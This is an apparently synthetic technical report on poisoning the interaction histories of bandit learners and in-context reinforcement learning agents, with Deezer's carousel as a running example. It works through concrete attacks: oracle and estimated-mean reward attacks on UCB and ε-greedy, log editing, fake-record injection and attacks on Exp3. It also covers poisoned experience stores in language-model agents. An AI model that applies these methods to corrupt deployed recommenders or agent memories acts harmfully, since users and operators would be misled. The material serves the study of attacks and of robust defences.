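# Poisoned interaction histories: corrupted rewards and observations in agents that learn from context

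## Agents that learn from their interaction history, and what an adversary can change

Poisoning an interaction history means falsifying the record an agent uses to choose its next action. The record holds past observations, actions and the reward that followed each action, and many systems keep learning from it after deployment. Recommender systems, for example, learn from clicks. Newer agents built on transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, read the record as part of their input and improve at a task while their weights (the numbers that training produced) stay the same. Someone who can write false entries into the record can therefore change what such an agent learns without touching its code or weights.

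The music streaming app Deezer shows users a carousel, a row of playlist covers to swipe through. In *Carousel Personalization in Music Streaming Apps with Contextual Bandits*, Bendada, Salha and Bontempelli (2020) treated the choice of covers as a learning problem. The system chose from 862 playlists to fill 12 slots per user, three of them visible before any swiping. It received a reward of 1 when a user streamed a displayed playlist and 0 when a user saw the playlist but didn't stream it, and it updated its estimates in batches. The team compared algorithms on a simulation of 974,960 anonymized users and then ran a live test on the app. The work led to deployment, according to *Contributions to Representation Learning with Graph Autoencoders and Applications to Music Recommendation* (2022), a thesis on Deezer's recommenders.

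Deezer (2026) classified 8% of all streams in 2025 as fraudulent. For fully AI-generated tracks, the share was as high as 85% in some months. According to The Next Web (2026), fraudsters usually upload AI-generated songs in bulk and pay bots and streaming farms to play them. Their aim is to collect royalties, and nothing in Deezer's announcement suggests that fake plays misled the carousel. Deezer also removes the AI-generated tracks it detects from its recommendations.

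Still, fake plays could mislead a system of this kind. The method that did best in the simulation started every playlist with a pessimistic guess, equivalent to one stream in 100 displays. If a playlist then earns 20 streams from 1,000 genuine displays, its estimated stream rate is 21/1,100, or 1.9%. Thirty undetected fake accounts that each stream it once raise the estimate to 51/1,130, or 4.5%. The method pools users into 100 taste groups, with one estimate per playlist for each group, so thirty accounts in one group can change what every real user in that group sees. Fake accounts can also do damage by ignoring the carousel. If an active user streams nothing from it, the system assumes they saw the first three covers and records a zero for each. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) describes the same trick in online advertising,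 where a bot repeatedly triggers a rival's ad without clicking until the ad looks like a poor earner.

### Bandits and regret

The carousel is an example of a bandit problem, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". The basic version has K options, called arms, and T rounds. In each round the learner picks one arm and receives a reward between 0 and 1, drawn at random from that arm's own distribution. The distributions are fixed, and the learner does not know them. It sees only the reward of the arm it picked, so it must sometimes try arms that look poor (exploration) instead of picking the one that looks best (exploitation). Deezer's carousel, which fills twelve slots at once, is a variant with several picks per round.

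Write $\mu(a)$ for the mean reward of arm $a$ and $\mu^*$ for the highest mean. The gap of an arm is $\Delta(a) = \mu^* - \mu(a)$, the average loss from playing that arm once. Regret adds up these losses. In the notation of Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, where $a_t$ is the arm that the learner picks in round $t$,

$$R(T) = \mu^* T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t).$$

If two arms have mean rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, a learner that plays the worse arm in 300 of 1,000 rounds has a regret of 30. A learner that never finds the better arm has regret proportional to the number of rounds, T. The literature calls this linear regret and treats it as failure. A learner succeeds if its regret grows more slowly than T, so that its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

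The crudest way to use the history is to average each arm's past rewards and play the arm with the highest average. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) shows how this greedy rule can get stuck through bad luck alone, without an adversary. Three arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The learner starts with an estimate of 0.5 for each, tries the third arm first and gets two 1s. Its estimate for that arm drifts to the true value of 0.7, while the other two stay at 0.5 because it has no data on them, so it keeps playing the worst arm forever.

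The ε-greedy algorithm fixes the rule by picking an arm at random with a small probability ε. (This ε is an exploration rate, unrelated to the ε in ε-contamination, which is the share of observations that are falsified.) The learner now returns to neglected arms, but in its random trials it tries hopeless arms as often as promising ones.

The upper confidence bound algorithm, or UCB, adds a margin for uncertainty to each arm's average reward and plays the arm with the highest total. In Slivkins's version, the margin is $\sqrt{2\log T / n}$, where $n$ is the number of times that arm has been played. UCB can therefore choose an arm because its average reward is high or because it has rarely been played.

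Arm elimination, also known as successive elimination, uses the same margin to decide which arms to discard. The learner plays all remaining arms in turn and permanently drops an arm once its average plus its margin falls below another arm's average minus that other arm's margin.

Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each arm's mean. For rewards of 0 and 1, it needs only two counts per arm, α and β. A reward of 1 adds one to α, a reward of 0 adds one to β, and the estimated mean is α/(α+β). The carousel arithmetic above used these counts, starting from α = 1 and β = 99. In each round, the learner draws one mean per arm from the distributions and plays the arm with the largest draw. In an example from Russo and colleagues, the learner has tried two arms a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third arm five times, with two successes. Thompson sampling then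 plays the three arms with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. The second arm is almost certainly worse than the first, but five trials are too few to rule out the third.

How little data these algorithms need before they settle on an arm matters a good deal for poisoning, and a short calculation shows it. Under arm elimination, a worse arm survives only while its confidence interval overlaps that of the best arm. If the learner has played each of them $n$ times, overlap requires

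$$\Delta \le 4\sqrt{\frac{2\log T}{n}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \le \frac{32\log T}{\Delta^2}.$$

With a gap of $\Delta = 0.1$ and $T$ equal to one million rounds, the learner plays the worse arm at most about 44,000 times, and usually far fewer. Each play adds $\Delta$ to the regret, so the regret from the arm is of order $(\log T)/\Delta$. UCB satisfies a bound of the same order. This is an excellent result when the rewards are uncorrupted, but it also means that the learner bases its choices in the remaining rounds on a small early sample.

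All of these algorithms reduce the history to a few numbers per arm, and they give a false reward the same weight as a true one. The resulting error lasts because a bandit learner sees rewards only for the arms it plays. If it wrongly scores the best arm low, it plays that arm less and so receives fewer of the true rewards that would correct the score. An ε-greedy learner eventually returns to the arm because it explores at random. The original form of UCB also returns, because the margin of an unplayed arm keeps growing slowly with time. Arm elimination cannot recover once it has dropped the best arm, because it never plays a dropped arm again.

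### Learning without changing the weights

In-context reinforcement learning (ICRL) uses training to obtain the kind of rule that a person writes by hand in a bandit algorithm. Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from rewards, usually in settings where the agent also observes a state (such as its position in a maze) and its actions affect the next state. In ICRL, a model with fixed weights receives the interaction history as its input, or context, and gets better at an unfamiliar task as the history grows.

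Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained such a model by imitation. They first ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm from scratch on many separate tasks and saved everything that happened, from the clumsy beginning to the competent end. They then trained a transformer to predict, at each point of these learning histories, which action the algorithm took next. If $h_{t-1}$ is the history up to the previous step, $o_t$ the current observation and $a_t$ the action that followed, training minimizes

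$$-\sum_{\text{tasks}}\sum_{t} \log P_\theta(a_t \mid h_{t-1}, o_t).$$

The context has to span several episodes (attempts at the task), long enough for the source algorithm to improve visibly. To predict the next action well, a model then has to infer from the history how good the algorithm already is and what the next improvement would be. Given a new task and an empty context, the trained model improves by itself, and it learned from less data than the algorithm it had imitated. A comparison model trained only on expert play, with no record of learning, did poorly on the bandit test.

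In Dark Room, one of their environments, an agent searches a nine-by-nine grid for a goal it cannot see. It observes its own coordinates, but only a reward of 1 on reaching the goal reveals where the goal is. All the model's information about the goal's location therefore comes from the reward entries in its context. An adversary who could insert a reward of 1 for a different square would give the model a different goal, or at least conflicting evidence about where the goal is.

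The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) has a different training target. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, draw a task at random, collect a set of interactions $D$ from it, pick a state $s_{\text{query}}$ and look up the best action $a^\star$ in that state. They can do so because, during training, they know the task. The model $M_\theta$ learns to name that action from the interactions alone, by minimizing

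$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{j} -\log M_\theta(a^\star \mid s_{\text{query}}, D_j),$$

where $D_j$ contains the first $j$ interactions. A model of Laskin and colleagues' kind predicts what a learner did next, mistakes included. DPT predicts what the learner should have done, however bad the play in $D$ was.

The training tasks for the bandit experiments had five arms with means drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, and histories of up to 500 plays. The trained model can be used offline or online. Offline, it receives a finished dataset and picks the action it rates most likely to be best. It matched Thompson sampling in this setting and clearly beat the greedy rule. Online, it starts with an empty history and repeatedly samples an action from its predictions and appends the result. It explores about as well as the hand-designed algorithms without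 having been trained to explore, and Lee and colleagues prove that under some conditions it carries out posterior sampling, which in bandits is Thompson sampling. The distinction matters for poisoning because the online model gathers its own evidence one reward at a time, while the offline model relies on a complete history that someone else has kept.

Language-model agents extend the idea to text. They may save trajectories (the full sequence of steps in a task), or lessons distilled from them, in an experience store and retrieve the relevant ones when a similar task comes up. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, a survey of ICRL in changing environments, Run and Ding (2026) describe the context as the output of a packing step, which selects, compresses and formats trajectories, demonstrations, retrieved memories and summaries to fit a limited space. They count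 language-model agents as borderline cases of ICRL, and only when stored experience changes later decisions in a repeated environment. A chatbot that remembers a user's name does not qualify. The condition is useful here too, because a false memory that never influences an action does not cause the kind of harm this report covers.

### Why poisoning becomes a threat at deployment

Most research on poisoning in reinforcement learning assumes that the attack happens during training. Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, explain that this was a natural assumption because a conventionally trained policy maps the current state to an action and doesn't use rewards after training. False rewards can therefore affect it only while its weights are still changing.

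An ICRL agent can be vulnerable even if its weights come from clean training, because it reads rewards to decide what to do. An adversary who supplies false rewards at deployment attacks the learning that the model does in context. Bandit algorithms have always been vulnerable in this way because they have no separate training phase. A language-model agent with an experience store is vulnerable too if it uses saved outcomes to guide its choices.

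Poison in the weights lasts until somebody retrains the model, whereas poison in the context lasts only as long as the context does. Laskin and colleagues' model, for instance, reads a queue of limited length, so a false reward drops out once enough new steps have come in. By then the queue may contain many steps that the agent took because of the false reward. These entries are genuine but contain little information about better options. An experience store has no such built-in limit, so an agent can retrieve a poisoned entry in a different task months later.

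### What an adversary can falsify

Each entry in an interaction history has several parts, and an adversary may be able to reach only some of them.

Researchers have studied the reward more than any other part of an entry. Fake streams, fake reviews and bot clicks change the reward and leave the rest of the entry correct. An adversary can make these changes with an account on the platform and doesn't need access to the system.

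An adversary can also alter observations. In contextual bandit problems, the learner sees some context before it chooses, such as the 97 numbers that describe a user's taste in Deezer's published data. An adversary who alters this context can make the learner credit rewards to the wrong kind of user without changing the rewards themselves. In a task with states, altering observations misleads the agent about which state it was in when the reward arrived, or which state it is in now.

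An adversary may also change which action is carried out. For example, the learner chooses arm 3, but arm 5 is pulled instead, and the result is recorded in the history under arm 3. The recorded reward is real, but it came from arm 5. A similar but harmless error occurs in carousels without any adversary. Deezer cannot tell exactly which covers a user swiped to, so it may record that the user ignored a cover that never appeared on the screen.

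Finally, the adversary can wait until the interaction is over and edit the stored record. It might change an old reward, delete a failure or insert an episode that never took place. Because this adversary knows how everything turned out, it can choose the most damaging edits, while an adversary who acts round by round must guess. An offline DPT and an agent with an experience store are both vulnerable, since they rely on records that existed before the current task began. This kind of attack also has the least theory behind it. The standard bandit models assume that a reward does not change once the learner has seen it, and Run and Ding list context poisoning and memory isolation among the open problems of their field.

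Sasnauskas and colleagues' survey of earlier attacks includes one more target, the transitions, which are the rules by which one state leads to another. An adversary who changes the transitions changes the environment itself, so the history accurately records an environment that has been tampered with. Similarly, a corrupted reward can be a false report or an accurate report of something that has changed. Lykouris and colleagues give two examples of corruption in a restaurant's ratings: fake reviews by competitors, which misreport the dinner, and construction work next door, which makes the dinner worse.

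### Measuring the adversary's effort

An adversary without limits can make any arm look like any other, so every guarantee depends on some measure of how much it may change. One measure is the budget C, the total size of the changes over all rounds. With rewards of 0 and 1, turning a single 0 into a 1 costs one unit. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, charge the adversary for the reward of the arm that the learner played:

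$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{T} |X_{I_t,t} - \tilde X_{I_t,t}|,$$

where $I_t$ is the arm, $X$ the true reward and $\tilde X$ the reward that the learner sees. The adversary of Lykouris and colleagues prepares false rewards for all arms at once, and its charge for the round is the largest of these changes, even if the learner ends up playing another arm.

The other measure is a rate. Under ε-contamination, which goes back to the statistician Peter Huber, each observation has a probability ε of being the adversary's value in place of the true one. To convert the rate into a budget, let $m$ be the average size of the change in a falsified round. About $\varepsilon T$ rounds carry a false reward, so the expected budget is

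$$\mathbb{E}[C] = \varepsilon\, m\, T.$$

If ε is fixed, C grows in proportion to T. An adversary that falsifies 5% of the rewards, changing each by 1, uses about 500 units in 10,000 rounds and about 50,000 in a million. A fixed budget of 500 units is enough to falsify 5% of the rewards in the shorter run but only 0.05% in the longer one. Suppose an algorithm guarantees regret of at most $\log T$ plus C, leaving out constants. If C is fixed, the loss per round goes to zero as the run gets longer, but if ε is fixed, the same guarantee allows an average loss of about $\varepsilon m$ per round, however long the run.

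A limit on the rate of corruption and a limit on its total size do not imply each other. A rate limits how often the adversary acts but not how large each change is. *CRIMED* (2023) therefore treats random corruption of unbounded size as a separate problem from corruption under a total budget, since one very large false reward can exceed any budget fixed in advance. Sasnauskas and colleagues combine a rate with a penalty on size. In their bandit experiments, the attacker learns one shift per arm, adds it to that arm's reward in the rounds it controls, and is penalized when the combined size of the shifts exceeds a limit B. This limit applies to the per-arm shifts, not to their sum over the run, so B is not interchangeable with another paper's C.

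The 8% of streams that Deezer counted as fraudulent is not an ε for the carousel either, because it covers only streams, which are the ones in the carousel's data. The carousel also learns from the zeros, which are far more numerous, and an idle fake account adds zeros that a count of fraudulent streams leaves out.

### Who moves first

Two adversaries with the same budget can differ greatly in power, depending on when they act. In the corruption model of Lykouris and colleagues, a round goes as follows:

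1. The learner settles on a probability for each arm.
2. Every arm generates a true reward.
3. The adversary, who knows these rewards, the probabilities and all earlier rounds, replaces whichever rewards it likes.
4. The learner draws an arm according to its probabilities and sees that arm's reward, true or false.

In Wang and colleagues' attack model, the learner plays an arm first. The adversary sees the arm and its true reward, then decides what the learner sees.

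The two models differ in whether the learner can protect itself by randomizing. To make the best arm look bad in the corruption model, the adversary has to falsify that arm's reward in every round, because it cannot know when the learner will draw the arm. In the attack model, it needs to falsify the reward only when the learner draws the arm. If the learner does not randomize, it loses this protection and the two models nearly coincide. UCB and arm elimination choose their arm by a fixed rule, so an adversary who knows the history can compute the next choice. Lykouris and colleagues point out that it can then corrupt the best arm exactly when the learner is about to play it.

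| Model | What the adversary knows when it acts | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | All true rewards of the round, the learner's probabilities, the past | Budget C, counting the largest change to any arm |
| Attack | The arm played and its true reward, the past | Budget C, counting changes to the played arm |
| ε-contamination, as in Sasnauskas and colleagues | The action and its true reward; the past too, if the attacker is adaptive | A probability ε of acting in any given step, plus a penalty on size |

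An adaptive attacker bases its changes on the agent's earlier behavior. The adversaries in the first two rows may always be adaptive. Sasnauskas and colleagues study both adaptive and non-adaptive attackers, and their non-adaptive attacker knows only the current step.

Papers use these names inconsistently, so a paper's protocol is a safer guide to its adversary than its title. For example, *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) uses "strong corruption" for an adversary who acts after seeing the action and the clean observation, as in the attack model.

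Fake accounts on a streaming service fit none of these models exactly. A bot account sees the carousel before it streams anything, so it acts second in its own rounds, as in the attack model, but it cannot change the rewards that genuine users produce. ε-contamination fits best, where ε is the share of carousel displays that go to fake accounts. A competitor who posts reviews without knowing which restaurants the platform will show next is closer to the corruption model.

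### Which rewards the regret counts

When true and observed rewards differ, "the reward lost" can be calculated from either, and papers differ on which they use. Lykouris and colleagues add up the corrupted rewards for both the learner and the best arm. Wang and colleagues add up the true ones. In both CRIMED and the work on strong corruptions, the falsification likewise changes what the learner sees but not what it earns.

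The two regrets differ by at most 2C, because falsification changes the learner's total reward by at most C and any single arm's total by at most C. When C is large, they can differ greatly. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta et al., 2019) considers two arms, one that always pays 1 and one that always pays 0, and an adversary who swaps the two rewards in each round with probability one half. Each arm now looks like a coin toss, and no algorithm can tell which is the good one. Measured by the corrupted rewards, the regret is zero apart from random fluctuation, because both arms pay one half on average. Measured by the true rewards, a learner that can only guess has a regret of about T/2, and the adversary's corruption also totals about T/2. Exp3, an algorithm for rewards that an adversary may set at will, can keep its regret near $\sqrt{T}$ at any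 level of corruption because that regret is measured by the corrupted rewards. In this example, it can meet that guarantee while playing the worthless arm half the time.

Regret should be measured in corrupted rewards when the adversary changes the payoff itself, and in true rewards when it changes only the report of the payoff. If construction work spoils a meal, the diner really does get the lower reward, so the corrupted reward is the one to count. Bots that stream a playlist change only the report, since no listener has enjoyed anything. Gupta and colleagues say that the goal under click fraud and fake reviews is to do well on the genuine rewards. Basu and colleagues (2022) take the same view of random corruption in *Bandits Corrupted by Nature*, arguing that regret against the corrupted distributions may not show whether a learner is any good. Most poisoning changes only the report,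 so "regret" will mean regret in true rewards unless otherwise stated.

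## How false rewards steer a bandit algorithm

An adversary can make a bandit algorithm play a bad arm in nearly every round by falsifying only a small number of rewards. Jun, Ma and colleagues proved this for ε-greedy and UCB in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2018). Their adversary follows the attack model, acting after it sees the chosen arm and its true reward, and tries to make the learner play one particular inferior arm, the target. They had in mind large recommender systems, where separate modules pick the arm, collect the reward and update the estimates, so an attacker can tamper with rewards as they pass between modules.

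### The oracle attack

Suppose first that the attacker knows every arm's mean reward. Whenever the learner plays an arm other than the target, the attacker lowers the reward by just enough to put that arm's mean a small margin $\xi$ below the target's. For arm $i$ this takes a reduction of

$$\max\{\mu_i - \mu_{\text{tgt}} + \xi,\; 0\},$$

where $\mu_{\text{tgt}}$ is the target's mean. The attacker leaves the target's own rewards alone. Jun and colleagues call this the oracle attack.

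The learner now faces an ordinary bandit problem in which the target is the best arm. If its regret grows as $\log T$, it plays each of the other arms on the order of $\log T$ times and the target in all remaining rounds. The attacker alters rewards only when the learner plays another arm, so the total change it makes to the rewards also grows as $\log T$.

Suppose a learner uses arm elimination for a million rounds on two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The attacker wants it to play the second arm. If the attacker turns a third of the better arm's 1s into 0s, that arm's apparent mean falls to 0.4. The target now looks better by 0.1, and by the earlier calculation the learner plays the better arm at most about 44,000 times. The attacker removes an average of 0.2 in reward per play of that arm, or at most about 8,800 in total. The learner loses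 an average of 0.1 in each of the remaining rounds, of which there are at least 956,000, so its regret is at least about 95,600. A more aggressive attack requires less total corruption. If the attacker turns two thirds of the 1s into 0s, the apparent gap grows to 0.3, the learner eliminates the better arm after at most 4,900 plays, and the total reward removed falls below 2,000.

The attacker could also raise the target's apparent mean to 0.7 by turning some of its 0s into 1s. This again changes rewards by an average of 0.2 per play, but the changes now fall on plays of the target, which a successful attack makes the learner choose almost every time. The total change is about 191,000 units and grows in proportion to T. Jun and colleagues saw the same contrast in simulation, where the total change grew logarithmically when the attacker lowered the other arm's rewards and linearly when it raised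 the target's.

### Attacking without knowing the means

Real attackers rarely know each arm's mean reward. An attacker could instead subtract a constant from every reward except the target arm's, but the constant has to exceed the largest lead in mean reward that any arm has over the target. In a test with a lead of 1, subtracting 1.2 worked, but subtracting 0.8 failed because the better arm still looked better by 0.2.

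Jun and colleagues' attacker estimates the leads instead. It sees the true rewards before it alters them, so it can keep honest averages while the learner's averages go wrong. Around each average it draws a confidence width,

$$\beta(N) = \sigma\left[\frac{2}{N}\log\left(\frac{K(\pi N)^2}{3\delta}\right)\right]^{1/2},$$

where $N$ is the number of times the learner has played the arm and $\sigma$ describes the noise (the rewards scatter no more widely than a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$). With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true mean of every arm lies within this width of its honest average throughout the run.

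Against ε-greedy, the attacker acts when the learner explores an arm other than the target. It reduces that one reward until the arm's average is at least $2\beta(N_{\text{tgt}})$ below the target's. The margin is two widths because the target's average may be one width too high now and one width too low later. The other arm's average does not change until the learner plays that arm again, so the target's average stays higher and the learner picks the target whenever it exploits. The learner then plays other arms only when it explores at random, which the attacker cannot influence.

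The cost therefore depends on how much the learner explores. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the exploration rate in round $t$, $E = \sum_t \varepsilon_t$ the expected number of exploration rounds, and $d_i = \max\{\mu_i-\mu_{\text{tgt}}, 0\}$ the lead of arm $i$ over the target. Jun and colleagues' first theorem states that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$ and in a long enough run, the learner plays each other arm fewer than

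$$\tilde N = \frac{E}{K} + \sqrt{3\,\frac{E}{K}\log\frac{K}{\delta}}$$

times, and the attacker pays less than

$$\tilde N\sum_i d_i + (K-1)\,\tilde N\left[\beta(\tilde N) + 3\beta(\tilde N_{\text{tgt}})\right],$$

where $\tilde N_{\text{tgt}} = T - E - \sqrt{3E\log(K/\delta)}$ is the guaranteed number of target plays. The first term pays for closing the leads, as in the oracle attack, and the second is the price of not knowing the means. In the usual version of ε-greedy, the exploration rate falls as $1/t$, so $E$ grows as $\log T$. The cost is then of order $(\sum_i d_i)\log T + \sigma K\sqrt{\log T}$, ignoring factors of $\log\log T$. If the learner explored at a fixed rate, both $E$ and this bound would grow in proportion to T. The attacker doesn't need to know the rate in either case. In a simulation with a lead of 0.1, the attacked learner played the worse arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds,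 compared with 6 when nobody interfered.

UCB is harder to keep away from an arm, because the margin it adds for uncertainty grows while the arm goes unplayed. In Jun and colleagues' version, the margin is $3\sigma\sqrt{\log t/N_i}$. The attacker answers by pushing the arm's average down by a further amount $\Delta_0$, which it chooses. UCB then returns to the arm only if the margin makes up for at least $\Delta_0$:

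$$3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_i}} > \Delta_0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N_i < \frac{9\sigma^2}{\Delta_0^2}\log t.$$

This inequality gives the second theorem. With probability at least $1-\delta$, UCB plays each other arm at most

$$n = 2 + \frac{9\sigma^2}{\Delta_0^2}\log T$$

times, and the attacker's total cost is at most

$$n\sum_{i}(d_i+\Delta_0) + \sigma(K-1)\sqrt{32\,n\log\frac{\pi^2Kn^2}{3\delta}},$$

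with both sums running over the arms other than the target. The theorem holds for $\delta \le 1/2$ and $T \ge 2K$.

In an example with two arms whose means differ by 1, $\sigma = \Delta_0 = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and 100,000 rounds, $n = 2 + 9 \ln(100{,}000) = 2 + 9 \times 11.51 = 105.6$. The first part of the bound on the attacker's total change to the rewards is $105.6 \times 1.1 = 116.2$. The square root in the second part is 219, and multiplying it by $\sigma$ gives 21.9. So with 95% probability, the learner plays the better arm at most about 106 times, and the attacker changes the rewards by at most about 138 in total. The learner's regret is nearly 99,900.

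The same formula shows what happens when the run is longer or the attacker pushes harder:

| Rounds T | Extra push $\Delta_0$ | Plays of the better arm, at most | Attacker's cost, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 106 | 138 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 126 | 163 |
| 100,000 | 0.5 | 6 | 13.3 |
| 100,000 | 1.02 | 3 | 8.7 |

The last row uses $\Delta_0 = 3\sigma\sqrt{\log T}$, which an attacker can set if it knows $T$ in advance. Jun and colleagues show that a choice of this order lowers the total corruption to about $K\sigma\sqrt{\log T}$, again up to $\log\log T$ factors. This leaves little room for improvement, because *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (Zuo, 2020) proves that any successful attack on UCB requires total corruption at least on the order of $\sqrt{\log T}$. For the example, Zuo's formula gives a minimum of about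 1.2 units.

In simulations of ten million rounds, the attack made UCB play the worse arm in all but two rounds. The attacker made most of the total reduction in rewards near the start, which pushed the better arm's average far down. After that, UCB's own rule for choosing arms kept it away from the better arm.

Each of these attacks is tailored to one algorithm. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) gives an attack that works on any algorithm whose regret grows as $\log T$. More generally, low regret on clean rewards is linked to attacks that need only a small total change to the rewards. When the algorithm pulls an arm other than the target, the attacker lowers the reward by that arm's estimated lead over the target plus the confidence widths of both arms. The attacker doesn't need to know which algorithm it is attacking, and its total change to the rewards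 is still only on the order of $\log T$. Against UCB in simulation, though, that total was much larger than for Jun and colleagues' attacker.

All of these attacks allow changes of any size, and the ones with the smallest total change need large changes to individual rewards. In the last row of the table, the attacker may change three rewards by a total of 8.7 units, or 2.9 each, when the true rewards average only 1 more than the target's. If rewards record clicks, a value of −2 is impossible, so the system would reject it or somebody would notice.

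### Poisoning a log before the learner reads it

Many systems update only every few hours or overnight, so an attacker can edit the stored log just before the update. Liu and Shroff look for the smallest changes, measured by the sum of their squares, that will make the learner choose the target in the next round. ε-greedy and UCB depend on the rewards only through averages, so the conditions on these changes are linear and standard software can find the best solution. Thompson sampling requires an approximation, which is also easy to compute. The attacker must have the entire log and know the algorithm.

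Liu and Shroff tested the method on logs of 1,000 rounds with five arms, always targeting the worst one. All 1,000 trials succeeded. They divided the size of the changes by the size of the original rewards, measuring each as the square root of the summed squares. This ratio stayed below 10% for ε-greedy, 2% for UCB and 5% for Thompson sampling.

In *Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits* (2018), Ma, Jun and colleagues used false rewards to steer a recommender that personalizes its choices. The attacker picks a type of user and an article, then edits the rewards in the log so that the system shows those users that article. The data came from a log of 8,000 visits to Yahoo's front page, with 20 articles. For each of three user types, the attacker chose the article that the system rated lowest for that type and got the system to show it by flipping 82, 9 and 19 rewards respectively.

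All of these flips changed a 0 to a 1 on the target article. This strategy was very inefficient against a learner that updates after every round, but a log has a fixed number of entries for the target, so the attacker's effort depends only on how many it edits and doesn't grow with later rounds. Raising one article's rewards also takes less work than lowering those of nineteen others, especially when those rewards are already low. The reported effort ratios imply that the log contained only about 250 clicks, a rate of roughly 3%.

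The 82 false clicks make up only 1% of the log, but they are easier to notice than that because they increase the number of clicks by a third. An operator could also notice that recommendations had changed. After two of the three attacks, about half of the users in the test data would have seen a different article than before. After the attack that needed only nine flips, the share was 7.5%. Ma and colleagues also found that the attack can't work on some types of user. If the log has no relevant data on either the target or some rival for that type of user, the system chooses between them using only its uncertainty margins, which false rewards don't change. More data removes this protection, so almost every type of user is open to attack when the log is large.

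Fake accounts can add records to a history but cannot alter genuine ones. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker with this limit. Unlike an attacker who can only alter genuine rewards, this one can report a reward for any arm, not only the one just played, because a fake customer can review any restaurant. Every false reward must also be valid, such as a rating from 1 to 5 stars.

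The attacker waits until UCB has played an arm on the order of $\log T$ times, then adds enough minimum rewards to pull the arm's average below a cautious estimate of the target arm's mean. If the arm averages 0.6 and the estimate is 0.4, adding half as many fake 0s as there are real records brings the average down to 0.4, and any more push it below. By then the arm has so many records that its uncertainty margin is small, and UCB does not play it again during the run. The attacker has to track the learner's averages and counts, and the target's mean must be clearly above the minimum reward. A variant of the attack also works when the attacker can add only small batches at intervals, and the number of fake records it needs grows more slowly than $T$.

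What if the target's mean is close to the minimum? Then the attacker cannot push the other arms clearly below it. Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Suppression*, work this out for fake records added to a log before UCB goes live and continues to learn from genuine feedback. Let $\rho$ be the distance from the minimum reward to the target's upper bound (its average plus its margin) at the end of the run. Every other arm's margin must fit inside $\rho$, which takes about $9\sigma^2\log T/\rho^2$ records per arm. The attacker can widen $\rho$ with fake top ratings for the target, but genuine feedback dilutes them over the run, so it needs about $\rho T$ of them when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The total number of fake records is roughly

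$$\rho T + (K-1)\frac{9\sigma^2\log T}{\rho^2}.$$

At the best value of $\rho$, the first term is twice the second, so the attacker uses two thirds of its fake records to raise the target. The total grows as $T^{2/3}(K\log T)^{1/3}$. For two arms with rewards of 0 and 1 and a million rounds, the attacker needs about 59,000 fake records, of which 40,000 are 1s for the target. If the target's mean is well above the minimum, on the order of $K\log T$ fake records are enough, nearly all of them for the other arms.

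The best $\rho$ in this example is about 0.04. A playlist that users stream in 1.9% of displays, like the one in the carousel example, falls below that. The cheapest attack therefore includes buying streams for it, although Jun and colleagues' analysis would suggest that this is merely a crude approach.

### Attacks on algorithms built for adversarial rewards

Exp3 and similar algorithms guarantee low regret even if an adversary sets the rewards, but only when regret is measured by the rewards the learner observes. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) shows that an attacker who falsifies those rewards can use this guarantee to steer the learner toward an arm of the attacker's choice.

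The attack requires only that the learner's regret over $T$ rounds grow no faster than $T^\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is 1/2 for Exp3. Whenever the learner plays an arm other than the target, the attacker reports a reward of 0. If the target arm always gives a reward of at least $\rho$, each of these plays adds at least $\rho$ to the regret in observed rewards. The regret bound therefore limits the number of such plays to order $T^\alpha/\rho$, and the attacker changes the reward by at most 1 in each. For Exp3, the total change to the rewards is of order $\sqrt T$. This is much more than the $\log T$ needed to attack UCB, because Exp3 keeps trying the other arms more often.

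If the target's reward is sometimes 0, the attacker must also raise it slightly, to a level that shrinks over time. The attacker must then know $\alpha$ (or an upper bound on it), and the total change to the rewards rises to $T^{(1+\alpha)/2}$, or $T^{3/4}$ for Exp3. Ma and Zhou prove that any attack that works without knowledge of the algorithm must, in some cases, change the rewards by a total of at least order $T^\alpha$. Their first attack matches this lower bound. Whether the more general one can be improved is an open question.

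In one experiment, the attacker's target arm had a true reward of 0.5 in every round, and the other arm had a true reward of 1. Over a million rounds, the attack raised the target's share of Exp3's choices from 1.5% to 98.5% while changing the reward by an average of 0.01 per round. When the target's true reward was 0, its share reached 92.4%, with an average change of 0.11 per round.

Ma and Zhou also attacked ExpRb, a version of Exp3 that tolerates an attack budget fixed in advance. In the easier experiment, ExpRb chose the target in 98.3%, 89.7% and 63.2% of rounds when set to tolerate budgets of $T^{0.5}$, $T^{0.7}$ and $T^{0.9}$, which amount to 1,000, about 16,000 and about 251,000 units. The attacker used about 17,000, 103,000 and 368,000 units, exceeding the budget each time, so these results don't contradict ExpRb's guarantee. Preparing ExpRb for a larger budget made the attacker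 use more units and succeed less often.

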